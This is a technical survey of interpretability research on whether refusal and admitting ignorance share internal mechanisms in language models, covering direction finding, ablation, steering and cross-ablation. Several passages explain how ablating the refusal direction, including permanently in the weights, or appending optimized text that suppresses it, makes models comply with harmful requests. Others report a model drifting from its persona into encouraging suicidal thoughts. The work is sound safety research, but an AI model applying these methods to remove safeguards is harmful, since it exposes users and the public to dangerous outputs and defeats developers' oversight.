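# Measuring whether two AI safety behaviors share an internal mechanism

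## What it means for two safety behaviors to share a mechanism

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to behave in ways that limit harm. For example, a well-trained model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, and it responds that it has no information about an unfamiliar person instead of inventing a biography. Developers use these safety behaviors alongside protections outside the model, such as a separate filter that screens its answers. Researchers have begun to study whether different safety behaviors depend on the same internal parts of a model, because this affects how much protection the behaviors provide together.

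If two safeguards each fail on 10% of dangerous occasions and their failures are independent, both fail on 1% of those occasions (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail together, both fail on 10%, and the developer gains nothing from the second one.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that defense in depth, the practice of stacking imperfect protections, works only to the extent that the protections fail under different conditions. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat a technique, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They reasoned from the literature without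 running experiments, and they describe the result as exploratory. They found that three cheap techniques share almost all their failure conditions: training on human ratings of a model's answers, training on ratings by another AI, and using a weak supervisor to train a stronger model. They attribute the overlap largely to the training pipeline that all three rely on.

Such a table shows where joint failure is possible, but not how often it would happen. It also covers only techniques that developers apply to a model. Behaviors inside a single finished model might also fail together, and researchers can test this by switching off part of the network and seeing which behaviors stop working.

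A model withholds an answer both when it refuses a harmful request and when it admits ignorance, often in nearly the same words but for largely unrelated reasons. A developer might hope that even after an attacker has talked a model out of refusing, it will still admit when it does not know some dangerous procedure. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the two behaviors have in common.

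### Directions, ablation and steering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it maintains a list of numbers called the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and a residual stream of 2,560 numbers per token.

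A list of 2,560 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and a property of the input may correspond to a direction in that space. The usual way to find one is a difference of means. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and average the activations at a chosen layer and token, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

For admitting ignorance, the two sets could be questions about invented people and questions about real ones. Once a researcher has a direction, there are two standard things to do with it. Steering adds a multiple α of the direction to the residual stream x, which strengthens the behavior, or weakens it if α is negative:

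x′ = x + αr

Ablation removes the part of x that lies along the direction. Writing r̂ for r scaled to length one,

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along r̂. Subtracting (r̂ · x)r̂ from x projects x onto the space perpendicular to r̂ and leaves its other components unchanged.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute the candidate directions. When they ablated the chosen direction at every layer and token, the models complied with harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. When they added it at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests, such as one to list the health benefits of yoga.

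A difference of means captures everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including unintended differences. A feature is a finer, interpretable unit of activation, such as one that responds to unfamiliar names. Researchers usually find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations using a few active units. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that accounts for a behavior.

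### Where two behaviors can share a cause

Refusing and admitting ignorance might use the same parts of the model at any of several points between the prompt and the withheld answer. They might also fail together without sharing any parts.

The network first has to detect the situation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, and found different detectors for the two cases. A request for bomb-making instructions activates features for bombs, then for making a bomb, then for dangerous requests more generally. Asking which sport Michael Batkin plays activates features for unfamiliar names, which feed into "can't answer" features. These are on by default, and features for well-known people such as Michael Jordan suppress them. When the researchers switched on the "known answer"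 features by hand, the model assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport.

A detector can keep working after the behavior it serves has stopped. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. To tell them apart, they followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When they fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept such requests, but their internal measure of harmfulness barely changed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in three models, a simple classifier could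 still identify moral content from the activations without error after the refusal direction was removed. An experiment that disables the decision to refuse can therefore miss a detector that refusal shares with another behavior, because the detector keeps working.

The model's general state, such as the persona it has adopted, lies further upstream. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play hundreds of characters and subtracted their average activation in character from their average activation in default mode. Steering toward the resulting direction reinforced helpful and harmless behavior, while drift away from it was associated with harmful behavior. Over a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, one model drifted from its default persona and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

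Admitting ignorance also seems to depend on the dialogue format. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", but in dialogue format it apologizes and says that it cannot find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the dialogue format feed both the "can't answer" features and, on the bomb request, the features for harmful requests. A model that stops acting as the Assistant could plausibly lose both behaviors at once, even though their detectors are separate.

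Two safety behaviors might also share the decision to decline. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of four prompts. Each set contained a question the model could not answer because it concerned something fictional or unsupported, a harmful request in the same form, and an acceptable version of each. Across six models, the shift in activations from an acceptable prompt to an unanswerable question pointed in largely the same direction as the shift to a harmful request, most strongly in the early to middle layers. The two shifts differed more near the end of the network. Son and colleagues call this pattern "commit-then-specify", meaning that the decision to decline forms before the specific reason for it. The evidence is mixed, because Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One*, removed most refusal from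 a Llama model without reducing its admissions of ignorance.

Two behaviors with separate decisions may still share the stage that words the answer. Son and colleagues found that, in the final layer of one model, the common direction favored "sorry" and "regret" and disfavored "yes" and "sure". Damage confined to this stage would change the wording of both behaviors but neither decision. It could also mislead an experimenter who identifies refusals by stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used this method but, because of its limits, also had a second model judge whether each answer was harmful.

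Finally, two behaviors can share a training history without sharing any internal parts. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse and to admit ignorance using only short English prompts. A long conversation in another language might then defeat both behaviors, even though they share no parts. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause makes several safeguards fail together, and here the cause is the training data. Dung and Mai's shared pipeline is the same problem on a larger scale. Disabling either behavior would leave the other intact, so a researcher who looked only for shared parts would miss the risk.

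Training history can also make two mechanisms look more different than they need to be, because developers often add the two behaviors at separate stages and from separate data. Son and colleagues therefore retrained three of their models under one procedure, teaching admission of ignorance first and refusal second. The reverse order gave high refusal rates but substantially damaged the models' general ability and factual accuracy.

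### Independence as a claim about interventions

Two behaviors are mechanistically independent when disabling or altering the mechanism of one leaves the other working as before, within a stated margin and for a stated class of changes. If a model admits ignorance on 82 of 100 unanswerable questions, and on 79 after a researcher ablates its refusal direction, then refusal and admitting ignorance count as independent under a five-point margin but not under a two-point margin. This result applies only to ablating that direction. Fine-tuning that removes refusal changes the network in other ways and might also remove the admissions of ignorance.

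Under this definition, reading a model's outputs is not enough to establish that two behaviors are independent. "I can't help with that" and "I have no record of such a person" are different answers, but the same decision to decline could produce both. A lack of correlation in ordinary use is also weak evidence of independence, because harmful requests and questions about obscure people seldom arrive together, and a component that both behaviors need may work for months without failing.

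Correlated behavior does not prove a shared mechanism. Zhao and colleagues found that their internal measures of harmfulness and refusal were correlated on plain requests to Llama 2. But the pattern did not hold for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused, which scored low on harmfulness.

Geometry is more tempting, because directions at right angles look like the picture of independence. If r and v are at right angles and v has length one, then ablating v does nothing to the component along r:

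r · (x − (v · x) v) = r · x

This holds at the point where the researcher intervenes. But the next layer transforms the altered stream nonlinearly, and what it adds may contain more or less of r than before. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this by searching for a second refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-of-means direction. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

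They also proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer examined. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Like mechanistic independence, this criterion is about the effects of interventions, but it concerns how strongly a direction is present, not what the model does. They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting it, and ablating any one of them could weaken refusal. In one small model, ablating four or more of them together got past refusal more often than ablating the difference of means alone. A single behavior can thus have several mechanisms, and disabling one does not necessarily disable the behavior.

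### Partial and one-way sharing

Most pairs of safety behaviors probably share part of a mechanism, so the question is how much they share. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for eleven sets of refusal prompts, which covered incomplete and unsupported requests as well as harmful ones. The directions differed, but ablating a single direction computed from prompts pooled across all eleven sets reduced refusal broadly across the categories. Their interpretation, which seems right, is that the types of refusal share a substantial component, but each also has a component of its own.

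Steering one behavior can change another even when their directions overlap only slightly. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found directions in Qwen3-4B for withholding an answer because the request is harmful, the model lacks the knowledge, or the question is ambiguous. At the layers where each direction worked best, the cosine similarities between them ran from 0.09 to 0.19, so they were fairly close to orthogonal, but steering along one still changed some of the other behaviors. In one example, they asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in a film. The unmodified model replied that it did not recall such a character. After they subtracted the harm direction, it named an actress who does not exist. An attacker who weakened refusal this way would, at least sometimes, also make the model less likely to admit ignorance.

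The effects were also asymmetric. Intervening on the ambiguity direction changed how often the model admitted missing knowledge but not how often it refused harmful requests, whereas intervening on the harm direction changed both of the other behaviors. Son and colleagues found a different asymmetry. Simple classifiers they trained on the activations to tell harmful requests from their harmless counterparts also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with 80 to 86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on unanswerable and answerable questions were 58 to 63% accurate on harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. These results only hint at the mechanism, because a classifier shows what information the activations contain, not what the model does with it.

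Developers need to know the direction of this kind of dependence because it determines which behavior can back up the other. Suppose that disabling refusal also disables the admission of ignorance, but disabling the admission of ignorance leaves refusal intact. Refusal can then serve as a backup when the admission of ignorance fails, but not the reverse, because disabling refusal in this way disables both.

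Each available method measures a different aspect of whether two behaviors share a mechanism. Comparing directions gives the angle between the vectors for the two behaviors at each layer. In cross-ablation, researchers disable what supports one behavior, measure how often the other still occurs, and then do the reverse. Comparing circuits and attribution graphs, which map the influences among features on a single prompt, shows which components appear in both behaviors. Attack tests show which attempts defeat each safeguard and how closely the two sets of results match. In fine-tuning experiments, researchers damage one behavior through further training and check whether the other also declines.

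## Comparing the directions that represent two behaviors

The cheapest way to look for a shared mechanism is to compute a direction for each behavior and measure the angle between them. A researcher collects contrasting prompts for each behavior, computes one direction per behavior at every layer, and takes the cosine similarity of the two:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Comparing the two directions takes a few hundred prompts and no changes to the model. The hardest parts are choosing the prompts and deciding what counts as a high or low result.

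### Collecting the prompts and computing the directions

The two sides of a contrast should differ in the behavior and in as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built such contrasts for Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, an opening instruction told the model that it was either honest or deceptive, and its reply began with the same unfinished statement of fact in both cases. They took activations only from the words of that statement, because the direction might otherwise have captured just the difference between the words "honest" and "deceptive". For sycophancy, a supposed professor made a claim, and the model either agreed with a false claim or gave the truth. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor was right and the model agreed, so a classifier that only detected agreement would misclassify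 them.

The direction also depends on how the researcher computes it. The main alternative to a difference of means is logistic regression, which fits a flat boundary between the two sets and uses the direction perpendicular to it. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering both. For sycophancy, the difference of means was better for detection and logistic regression was better for steering. A comparison between two behaviors should therefore use the same method, layer and token position for both.

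The comparison should also cover every layer, because the angle between two directions can change from layer to layer. In Qwen3-4B, Itai and colleagues found that in deeper layers, the direction for ambiguous questions became more similar to the direction for missing knowledge and less similar to the direction for harmful requests.

### What counts as a high or low cosine

Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, and scale the other to length one, their cosine is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.02, and even a cosine of 0.1 is five standard deviations from zero.

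This baseline makes it too easy to find a relationship, because real activations do not spread evenly over all dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that a Llama model's activations on true and false statements effectively occupied fewer than 100 of its 8,192 dimensions. Cosines between unrelated directions have a standard deviation of about 0.1 in a 100-dimensional space, compared with 0.011 in the full space. Researchers can get a more realistic chance level by computing directions in the same model for contrasts unrelated to either behavior, such as questions about cooking versus questions about sports, and measuring their cosines with the two behaviors' directions.

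At the other end of the scale, two estimates of the same direction do not reach 1, because each comes from a limited sample of prompts. To find the realistic maximum, split one behavior's prompts in half at random, compute a direction from each half and take the cosine. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives a formula for the expected result. Suppose each set has n prompts, its activations scatter around their mean with standard deviation σ in every dimension, and the two means are a distance δ apart. Each half then yields the true difference plus noise with variance 4σ²/n per dimension. The expected dot product of the two estimates is δ², and the expected squared length of each is δ² + 4dσ²/n. Dividing one by the other gives

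expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = n(δ/σ)²/d

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, Varshney measured split-half cosines of 0.979 to 0.994, depending on the layer. Those two sets are far apart. If the sets for a subtler behavior were a tenth as far apart as these are at the best layer, the formula would give a split-half cosine of 0.61. Two behaviors with exactly the same underlying direction would then also have a cosine of about 0.61, if the researcher estimated each direction from a sample the size of one half. A researcher who compared that figure with 1 would wrongly conclude that the directions differed. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this mistake by comparing the cosine between its two directions, which concern the penalties for missed cases and for false alarms, with a split-half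 value for each.

Varshney tested whether a model's refusal direction survives quantization, which means storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits per weight, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965. This was below the split-half value of 0.980 by more than sampling noise would explain, so the direction had moved. At 8 bits, the cosine was 0.9999. Varshney calls this "no detected movement" and argues that a claim of preservation would need a test against a margin fixed in advance. A claim that two directions are orthogonal would need the same kind of test, because a cosine that is statistically indistinguishable from zero may only mean that the sample was small.

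### Probe transfer

Another test is to train a classifier, called a probe, on one behavior and apply it to the other. The probe is usually linear, meaning it takes the dot product of the activations with a learned direction and compares the result with a threshold. Transfer can be one-sided, as Son and colleagues found with harmful requests and unanswerable questions, so a researcher should run the test both ways. The cosine between two directions can't show this asymmetry because it doesn't depend on their order.

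The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example of the behavior above a random counterexample. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC is safer than accuracy because a threshold that suits one behavior may be wrong for the other, even when the direction works for both. In a simulation by Varshney, shifting the scores by a constant cut accuracy from 0.735 to 0.550 but left the AUROC unchanged. Son and colleagues reported accuracy, so misplaced thresholds may account for part of the asymmetry they found.

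Two behaviors can share a direction even when a probe trained on one fails on the other. Ying and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other kinds but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own earlier answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, so the datasets shared a direction that the separate probes had missed.

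A score well below 0.5 is also informative. For another dataset, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements went against the user's expectations and counted as lies. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had evidently learned something relevant to truth, but with the sign reversed.

Successful transfer also doesn't show that the model uses the direction. When Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along the common direction, it became slightly worse at favoring correct answers over incorrect ones, whereas steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of statement made it slightly better.

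Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well their probes transferred. A version weighted by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, accounted for 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

The weighting discounts dimensions in which the activations barely vary, where a difference between two probes has almost no effect on their scores. Computing the weighted cosine requires only activations the researcher already has, so there is little reason not to report it beside the ordinary cosine.

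Before comparing two behaviors, it also helps to check that each is one behavior rather than several. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with very good transfer within each cluster and poor transfer between them. The angle between the sycophancy and refusal directions might therefore differ considerably depending on which cluster is used to compute the sycophancy direction.

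### Why a small cosine does not show independence

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared the refusal direction with a direction for a compliant persona. They describe the two as approximately orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yet when they steered the Llama model toward the compliant persona, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 97% to 2%. Much of this drop was due to general damage, since 56% of the answers were incoherent and only 42% were coherent and not refusals. But the effect depended on the persona direction. When they removed that direction two layers after adding it, the refusal rate recovered to 86%, whereas removing a random direction at the same layer left it at 2%.

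More generally, cosine similarity does not reliably predict the side effects of steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that it explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one behavior changed others. However, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that a steering vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted its effect on safety.

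Even exactly orthogonal directions can affect each other, as Wollschläger and colleagues found with two refusal directions. The first was the usual difference of means, and they used an optimizer to find a second orthogonal to it. Adding this second vector produced refusals, ablating it reduced them, and answers to harmless requests changed little. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model and recorded the cosine between the activations and each direction at the last token in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either direction weakened the activations' alignment with the other in later layers.

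### Representational independence

To state their stricter criterion, representational independence, in symbols, write x(l) for the activations at layer l in a normal run, and x₋ᵥ(l) for the activations at the same layer when v is ablated throughout. Then r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers L if, for every layer l in L,

cos(x(l), r) = cos(x₋ᵥ(l), r) and cos(x(l), v) = cos(x₋ᵣ(l), v)

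To find directions that come close to this, Wollschläger and colleagues had the optimizer also minimize the average squared violation:

(1/|L|) Σ [ (cos(x(l), r) − cos(x₋ᵥ(l), r))² + (cos(x(l), v) − cos(x₋ᵣ(l), v))² ]

The sum ran over the first 90% of the layers, because applying the penalty close to the output constrained the model's answers too much. After finding one direction nearly independent of the difference of means, they searched for another nearly independent of both, and so on. Later directions had less effect on refusal, but for several directions the effect stayed far above that of a random vector.

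In Gemma 2 2B, refusal weakened further with each additional direction ablated, while combining difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This supports the claim that refusal has several mechanisms, because ablating several directions at once should add little if they all act on one mechanism in the same way. But the control is weak. Difference-of-means directions from different layers may be very similar, so ablating more of them may remove little that is new. A better control would be to ablate the same number of orthogonal directions that fail the independence criterion.

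The optimizer trained every direction toward the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues list as a limitation. The directions may therefore be different ways of disrupting one late stage that all refusals pass through.

The criterion also considers only how strongly a direction is present, which they tracked at the last token. Ablation might change something at an earlier token, or outside both directions, that the model uses later. Cosine also depends on the length of the activation vector x. If x has a cosine of 0.3 with the ablated direction v, ablation shortens x by about 5%. This slightly raises the cosine of x with every direction perpendicular to v, even though the components along those directions stay the same.

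Finally, an optimizer can find directions that the model seldom uses. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether prompts can affect one of their independent directions by optimizing strings of text to suppress it when appended to harmful requests. The direction became much weaker, and the model complied 36% of the time. But the optimization also rewarded compliant answers, so the weaker direction may not have caused the compliance. Optimized strings are also poor evidence about the prompts that people ordinarily write.

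For two different behaviors, the criterion is still a clear improvement on the angle alone. A researcher can take r from refusals and v from admissions of ignorance, ablate each in turn, and see whether the other weakens in later layers. This requires only two extra runs per prompt and can catch interactions that arise after the point where the researcher measured the angle.

### Why a large cosine does not show a shared mechanism

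Two directions can also resemble each other because of unintended differences between the sets of prompts. If the harmful requests and the unanswerable questions are both longer than their counterparts, or more formal, or about stranger topics, both directions will include that difference. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length 2, which reflects only wording, and a part of length 1 that is specific to its behavior. If the three parts are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, even though the parts specific to the behaviors have nothing in common.

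Using the same control prompts for both behaviors also makes their directions look more similar. Suppose a researcher subtracts the average activation for ordinary questions from both the average for harmful prompts and the average for unanswerable ones. If the three averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5 regardless of how the model processes the prompts. Using separate controls for each behavior removes this artifact.

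Published cosines for harmful and unanswerable requests range from under 0.2 to almost 0.8, and differences in prompts may be one reason. Within each matched set of prompts, Son and colleagues, who reported the high values, changed the target of the request, such as the person whose phone number the user wants, and kept the rest as similar as possible. At every layer, activations for the two kinds of declined prompt were less similar to each other than activations for the two kinds of control prompt. Similar templates therefore do not explain why the declined prompts resemble each other.

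The swaps could still have something in common, such as replacing an odd target with a familiar one. Son and colleagues also kept only the sets of prompts on which all six models declined both requests and answered both controls. The directions must therefore include whatever distinguishes a model about to decline from one about to answer. That similarity is real, but it could arise at the end of two otherwise separate processes.

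### Telling recognition apart from response

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so comparing the two kinds of request doesn't separate recognizing harm from declining to help. Zhao and colleagues separated them by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options", a trading strategy. They examined the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting markers that follow it, just before the reply begins. At the end of the instruction, these exceptions mostly resembled other requests that were equally harmful or harmless, but at the end of the markers, they resembled requests that had received the same response.

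They therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the markers. The cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is low, but it might be partly because the directions were computed at different positions. Ordinary steering did not distinguish the directions either. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer made the model refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them.

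To break this tie, they used the inversion question described earlier, about whether the request could cause harm. On a plain request, a stronger judgment of harm and a stronger inclination to refuse both lead the model to decline. On the inversion question, the two favor opposite answers, as steering harmless requests showed. Harmful requests gave a matching result in Qwen2, where subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "No" but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

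Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole prompt because it had little effect when restricted to the instruction. The refusal direction could therefore push the model directly toward the word "No", however harmful the model represented the request to be. Applying both directions to the same tokens would be a fairer test, though the refusal direction's weak effect on the instruction alone also suggests that it does not represent harm. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof that harmfulness and refusal are separable, which seems about right.

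Recognizing harm may involve several mechanisms. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other risk categories, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. Subtracting this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to the inversion question on all the test requests about hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so on only 32% of them, and subtracting an average over all categories did so on 52%. A comparison that uses one overall harmfulness direction could therefore miss a mechanism that a second behavior shares with recognizing only one kind of harm.

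The distinction between recognition and response also matters when one safeguard is used to back up another. Zhao and colleagues built a filter that detects harmfulness from the model's own activations, and tested it on requests the model had failed to refuse. On persuasively worded requests to Qwen2, the filter caught 75%, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify unsafe content. On requests inserted into deceptive templates, the filter caught 54% and Llama Guard 3 caught 91%. Some persuasive prompts also lowered the internal measure of harmfulness, and in those cases both refusal and the filter failed.

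A researcher could adapt the inversion question to admissions of ignorance. After a question about Michael Batkin, the researcher would ask the model whether it lacks information about him and have it answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along a direction for missing knowledge should push the answer toward "Certainly", while a general direction for declining should push it toward "No". If the harmfulness direction also pushed the answer toward "Certainly", that would suggest the two behaviors share something that comes before the decision to decline.

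## Disabling one behavior and measuring the other

In cross-ablation, a researcher disables one behavior and measures the other. This directly tests what happens when one behavior fails, whereas the angle between two directions is only indirect evidence. The method grew out of the 2024 experiments described earlier, in which Arditi and colleagues found a single refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

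They also showed how to make the ablation permanent. For every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that writes along the refusal direction r̂:

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The edited model behaves exactly like one with the direction removed during each run, so researchers can test it on any benchmark. Arditi and colleagues found that the largest model in each of five families scored within 1.5 points of its original result on tests of general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, all five lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points.

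Disabling refusal made the models slightly less truthful, an early example of a cross-effect. The drop is hard to interpret because TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. The models may have become less cautious on those topics rather than less truthful in general. To find out, researchers would also need to intervene on truthfulness and test whether the models still refuse.

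### Filling in the cross-effect table

Cross-ablation needs two behaviors, with a test set and a disabling intervention for each. The test sets should include harmless requests and answerable questions, because a model that declined everything would otherwise get a perfect score on both.

The researcher first confirms that each intervention changes the behavior it targets. If ablating the supposed refusal direction barely reduces refusal, its failure to change how often the model admits ignorance is not evidence that the two behaviors have separate mechanisms. Once both interventions pass this check, the researcher tests each one on the other behavior's test set.

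The next step is to repeat the measurements with control directions, since any disturbance might change the answers a little. A random vector of the same length is a reasonable control for steering but is usually too weak for ablation. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, ablating a random direction removes, on average, 1/2,560 of the squared length of the activations, whereas ablating a difference of means usually removes much more. A fairer control for ablation is a direction that removes a similar amount but comes from an unrelated contrast, such as the earlier one between cooking and sports questions. Several controls are better than one, because a single direction might have an unusual effect by chance.

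Finally, the researcher checks the model's general ability. An ablation that damages the whole network can make both behaviors fail, which would look like a shared mechanism.

The results go into a table with interventions as rows and behaviors as columns. Here is an invented example with 100 harmful requests and 100 unanswerable questions:

| Intervention | Refuses harmful requests | Admits ignorance | General knowledge score |
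|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 82% | 70% |
| Control directions (average) | 95% | 81% | 70% |
| Ablate refusal | 10% | 51% | 69% |
| Ablate admission of ignorance | 90% | 21% | 69% |

Ablating refusal lowers admissions of ignorance by 30 points relative to the controls. Whether that is a lot depends on how far they can fall, so it helps to divide by the effect of the behavior's own ablation. Write B(control), B(A) and B(B) for the rate of behavior B under the control directions, under ablation of A and under ablation of B itself. The normalized cross-effect of A on B is

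C(A→B) = [B(control) − B(A)] / [B(control) − B(B)]

A value of 0 means that ablating A leaves B as it was, and a value of 1 means that it harms B as much as B's own ablation does. Negative values mean that B became stronger. In the example,

C(refusal → ignorance) = (81 − 51) / (81 − 21) = 0.50

C(ignorance → refusal) = (95 − 90) / (95 − 10) = 0.06

Disabling refusal reduces admissions of ignorance half as much as targeting them directly does. Disabling admissions of ignorance has little effect on refusal, and possibly none. The two refusal rates differ by 5 points, with a standard error of almost 4 points if we treat them as independent samples. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 1.2 points.

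A small denominator can inflate the cross-effect, which is another reason to check each intervention on its own behavior. If ablating B's direction lowered B by only 2 points and ablating A's direction lowered B by 3, the cross-effect would be 1.5 but would mean very little.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* applied parts of this procedure to eleven sets of prompts that models decline. Seven concerned safety or content policy, including hate speech, crime and professional advice. The other four were incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, questions that treat the model as a person, and requests for things the model cannot do, such as transcribing audio. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each set in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

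In Gemma, the cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories. The typical values are weak evidence of a shared mechanism because ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts as controls, and sharing controls can by itself produce a cosine of 0.5.

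The directions looked much more alike when used for steering. The test set contained 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused 50% of each half. After strong steering along any of the eleven directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of each half. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and almost none on Qwen.

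The results are this uniform partly because refusal rates cannot exceed 100%. At a weaker setting on Gemma, the four directions unrelated to safety made the model refuse 38 to 40% of harmless prompts, while the other seven made it refuse 56 to 82%. The directions also produced different kinds of refusal. When Joad and colleagues asked the model how to steal money from an old lady, steering along the direction for incomplete requests made it reply that it did not understand. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person made it reply that, as an AI, it was incapable of stealing.

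Ablation gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed one direction at a time and counted how many previously refused prompts the model no longer refused. Removing the core safety direction, computed from a dataset of harmful requests called WildGuardMix, ended 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, 12.5% in Qwen and 14.1% in Llama. The effects of removing other single-category directions varied widely. Removing one computed from XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, ended at least 73% of refusals in Qwen but no more than 4% in Gemma.

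The main results also report that a direction computed from all eleven categories flipped 69.5% in Llama, 81.1% in Gemma and 87.1% in Qwen. The detailed results in the appendix support a weaker claim. Qwen's 87.1% belongs to a direction computed from WildGuardMix alone. The other two figures are each the best of five random draws of a recipe that selected short, clearly refused questions from every category. On average, that recipe flipped 51% in Qwen, 66% in Llama and 79% in Gemma. Sampling equally from all categories without this selection flipped only 27 to 46% on average. (The Llama figures may also be slightly high, because its test prompts were ones that a Qwen model had refused, and Llama might have answered some of them without any ablation.)

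Mixing categories is therefore only part of the explanation. In Gemma, two directions from WildGuardMix flipped 1.8% and 75.8% of refusals, so the choice of prompts within one dataset made a large difference. The weaker direction also fails the own-behavior check, since it flipped only 2.5% of refusals in the seven safety and content-policy categories, so its small effect on the other four categories is not evidence that they are independent of safety refusals.

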